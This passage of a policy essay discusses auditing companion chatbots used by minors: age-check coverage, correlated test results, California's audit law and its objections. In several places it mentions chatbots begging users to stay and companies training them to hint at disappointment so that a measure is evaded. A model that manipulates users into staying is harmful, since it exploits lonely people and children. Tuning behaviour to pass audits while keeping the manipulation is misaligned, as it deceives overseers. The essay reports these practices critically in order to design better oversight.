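For safeguards reserved for minors, the age check usually matters more than the reminder. If a company identifies 70 percent of minors and the reminder works for 99 percent of those each week, 69 percent of all minors get it in a given week (0.70 × 0.99), and only 62 percent get every reminder they are due over the 12 weeks. A perfect reminder would raise the weekly figure to only 70 percent, but identifying 90 percent of minors would raise it to 89 percent. If the company showed the reminder to all users, 99 percent of minors would get it in any one week.

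### Why 299 chats with one model may not be 299 tests

All of these figures hold only if the tests are independent, and tests of a single model version usually aren't. If a model has learned to beg users to stay when they mention an empty house, it will probably do so in every conversation where they mention one. A tester whose scripts never mention an empty house could run 10,000 conversations and find nothing wrong.

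Survey statisticians have a rough correction for correlated results. Suppose a laboratory writes 30 scripts and runs each ten times, and the results within a script have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 conversations then provide about as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 55, independent ones. If none fails, the laboratory can rule out a failure rate above about 5 percent, compared with 1 percent if all 300 were independent. Writing more scripts would help far more than repeating the same ones.

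A clean result also applies only to the version tested. OpenAI compared the scores of two versions of GPT-5 that were seven weeks apart, and a company that kept up that pace would release about 15 versions in two years. An auditor should repeat the full test after any change to the model, the character's instructions, the memory, the age check or the safety filters. Between those tests, the auditor could catch a serious decline fairly cheaply by running 59 fresh conversations on a date the company can't predict.

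### What California will require

Adam's Law requires independent audits, but they will cover only part of this. Existing services need their first audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. A company also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children, so an early audit depends on the company's judgment.

The auditor examines the company's internal controls and reports whether it has set up suitable policies and followed them. The law gives auditors access to the documents they reasonably need, including records of the company's tests, but the company can make them read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. The law does not require auditors to run test accounts or sample conversations. An auditor who trusted the paperwork might have passed the game platform in Xiamen, which had built an anti-addiction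 system without really using it. The public will see only a high-level summary of the audit, while the attorney general will get a fuller one and can demand the whole report for cause.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes an earlier version of the law, with annual audits and a process for approved researchers to study anonymized, aggregated audit data. The final law omits that process and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032. The exemption would leave out most of the small providers that concern people worried about displacement.

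Common Sense Media, a children's media group, and Encode, an AI safety group, supported the bill. OpenAI (2026) also supported it, and its letter to the governor lists independent audits among the provisions it favors. OpenAI and Common Sense Media (2026) had already proposed a ballot measure that included independent safety audits, but they later put the measure on hold. LAist reports that some advocacy groups had objected that the measure defined harm to children too narrowly.

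The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the industry opposition, argued in the coalition's letter that giving audit reports to academics or advocacy groups would expose sensitive business information without improving accountability (CalChamber, 2026). TechNet, another trade group, pointed out that legislators had removed an audit requirement from the 2025 law after similar objections.

Other new laws may supply the auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets independence standards for them, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which independent organizations assess AI models, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, that requires outside audits of large frontier developers, MLex (2026)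 reports. None of the three laws is specifically about chatbot relationships.

### Objections to auditing

People tell companion chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and an auditor who reads those conversations intrudes further on their privacy. Most of the six layers avoid this. Test accounts contain no real person's secrets, event records don't need to include message text, and panel members have agreed to take part. The problem remains for duties about what the chatbot says, because even a grading model that exports only scores has to process private messages.

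Privacy rules can also destroy evidence. The earlier California bill would have required companies to delete children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. That would have protected children from leaks but made it nearly impossible to reconstruct how a relationship had developed. A record of events without the text could have survived the deletion. The final law drops the 48-hour rule. It requires companies to keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years if they know that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the chatbot, or if they have warned a parent of an imminent threat.

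Cost is a more practical worry. CalChamber says that companies audited under European law have spent millions of dollars on outside fees, had few qualified auditors to choose from, and had to begin each audit as soon as the last one ended. A startup could not afford that. California has answered part of the complaint by allowing one audit to cover a set of comparable chatbots and choosing a two-year cycle, which Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, had recommended. Regulators could also run the cheap tests on small companies themselves, so that companies exempt from full audits would still be checked.

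The coalition's better argument is that auditors need clear standards to work from, and nobody has one for a chatbot's emotional effect on a child. Career researchers disagree about the effects of technology, so an accounting firm is unlikely to settle the question. This is a good reason not to ask an auditor to certify that a chatbot causes no dependence, and it strengthens the case for having a research panel assess outcomes. An auditor could still check whether the chatbot makes it hard for a user to say goodbye.

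Companies can improve their scores on a published measure without changing the behavior it was meant to reduce. If a regulator counts how often a chatbot begs users to stay, a company may train it to hint at disappointment instead. A company may also show every required reminder in a form that users close without reading. Regulators can make this harder by keeping some of the test conversations secret and replacing them often. Companies still deserve to know what the law expects of them, so a regulator could publish the duty and examples of breaches but not the exact scripts. If the scores improved but the panel's members were no better off, the regulator would have reason to change the measure.

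The most serious objection is that a log of intimate conversations as complete as China's gaming log would let a government see who was lonely, and when. Auditors can also end up deciding what a good relationship is. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the earlier bill's ban on excessive flattery was so vague that it invited censorship. The final law still bars flattery "disproportionate to the context", which leaves much to the auditor's judgment.

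Legislators could limit this power by keeping names and conversations away from the government. An independent body could hold the hashes, approve researchers and release only totals, and the regulator would need a specific reason to see more. For adults, the audit could cover only duties that can be checked without reading private messages, such as showing reminders and letting people leave. That would miss some manipulation, but a government that wanted to catch it would have to explain why that justifies having someone read adults' private conversations.
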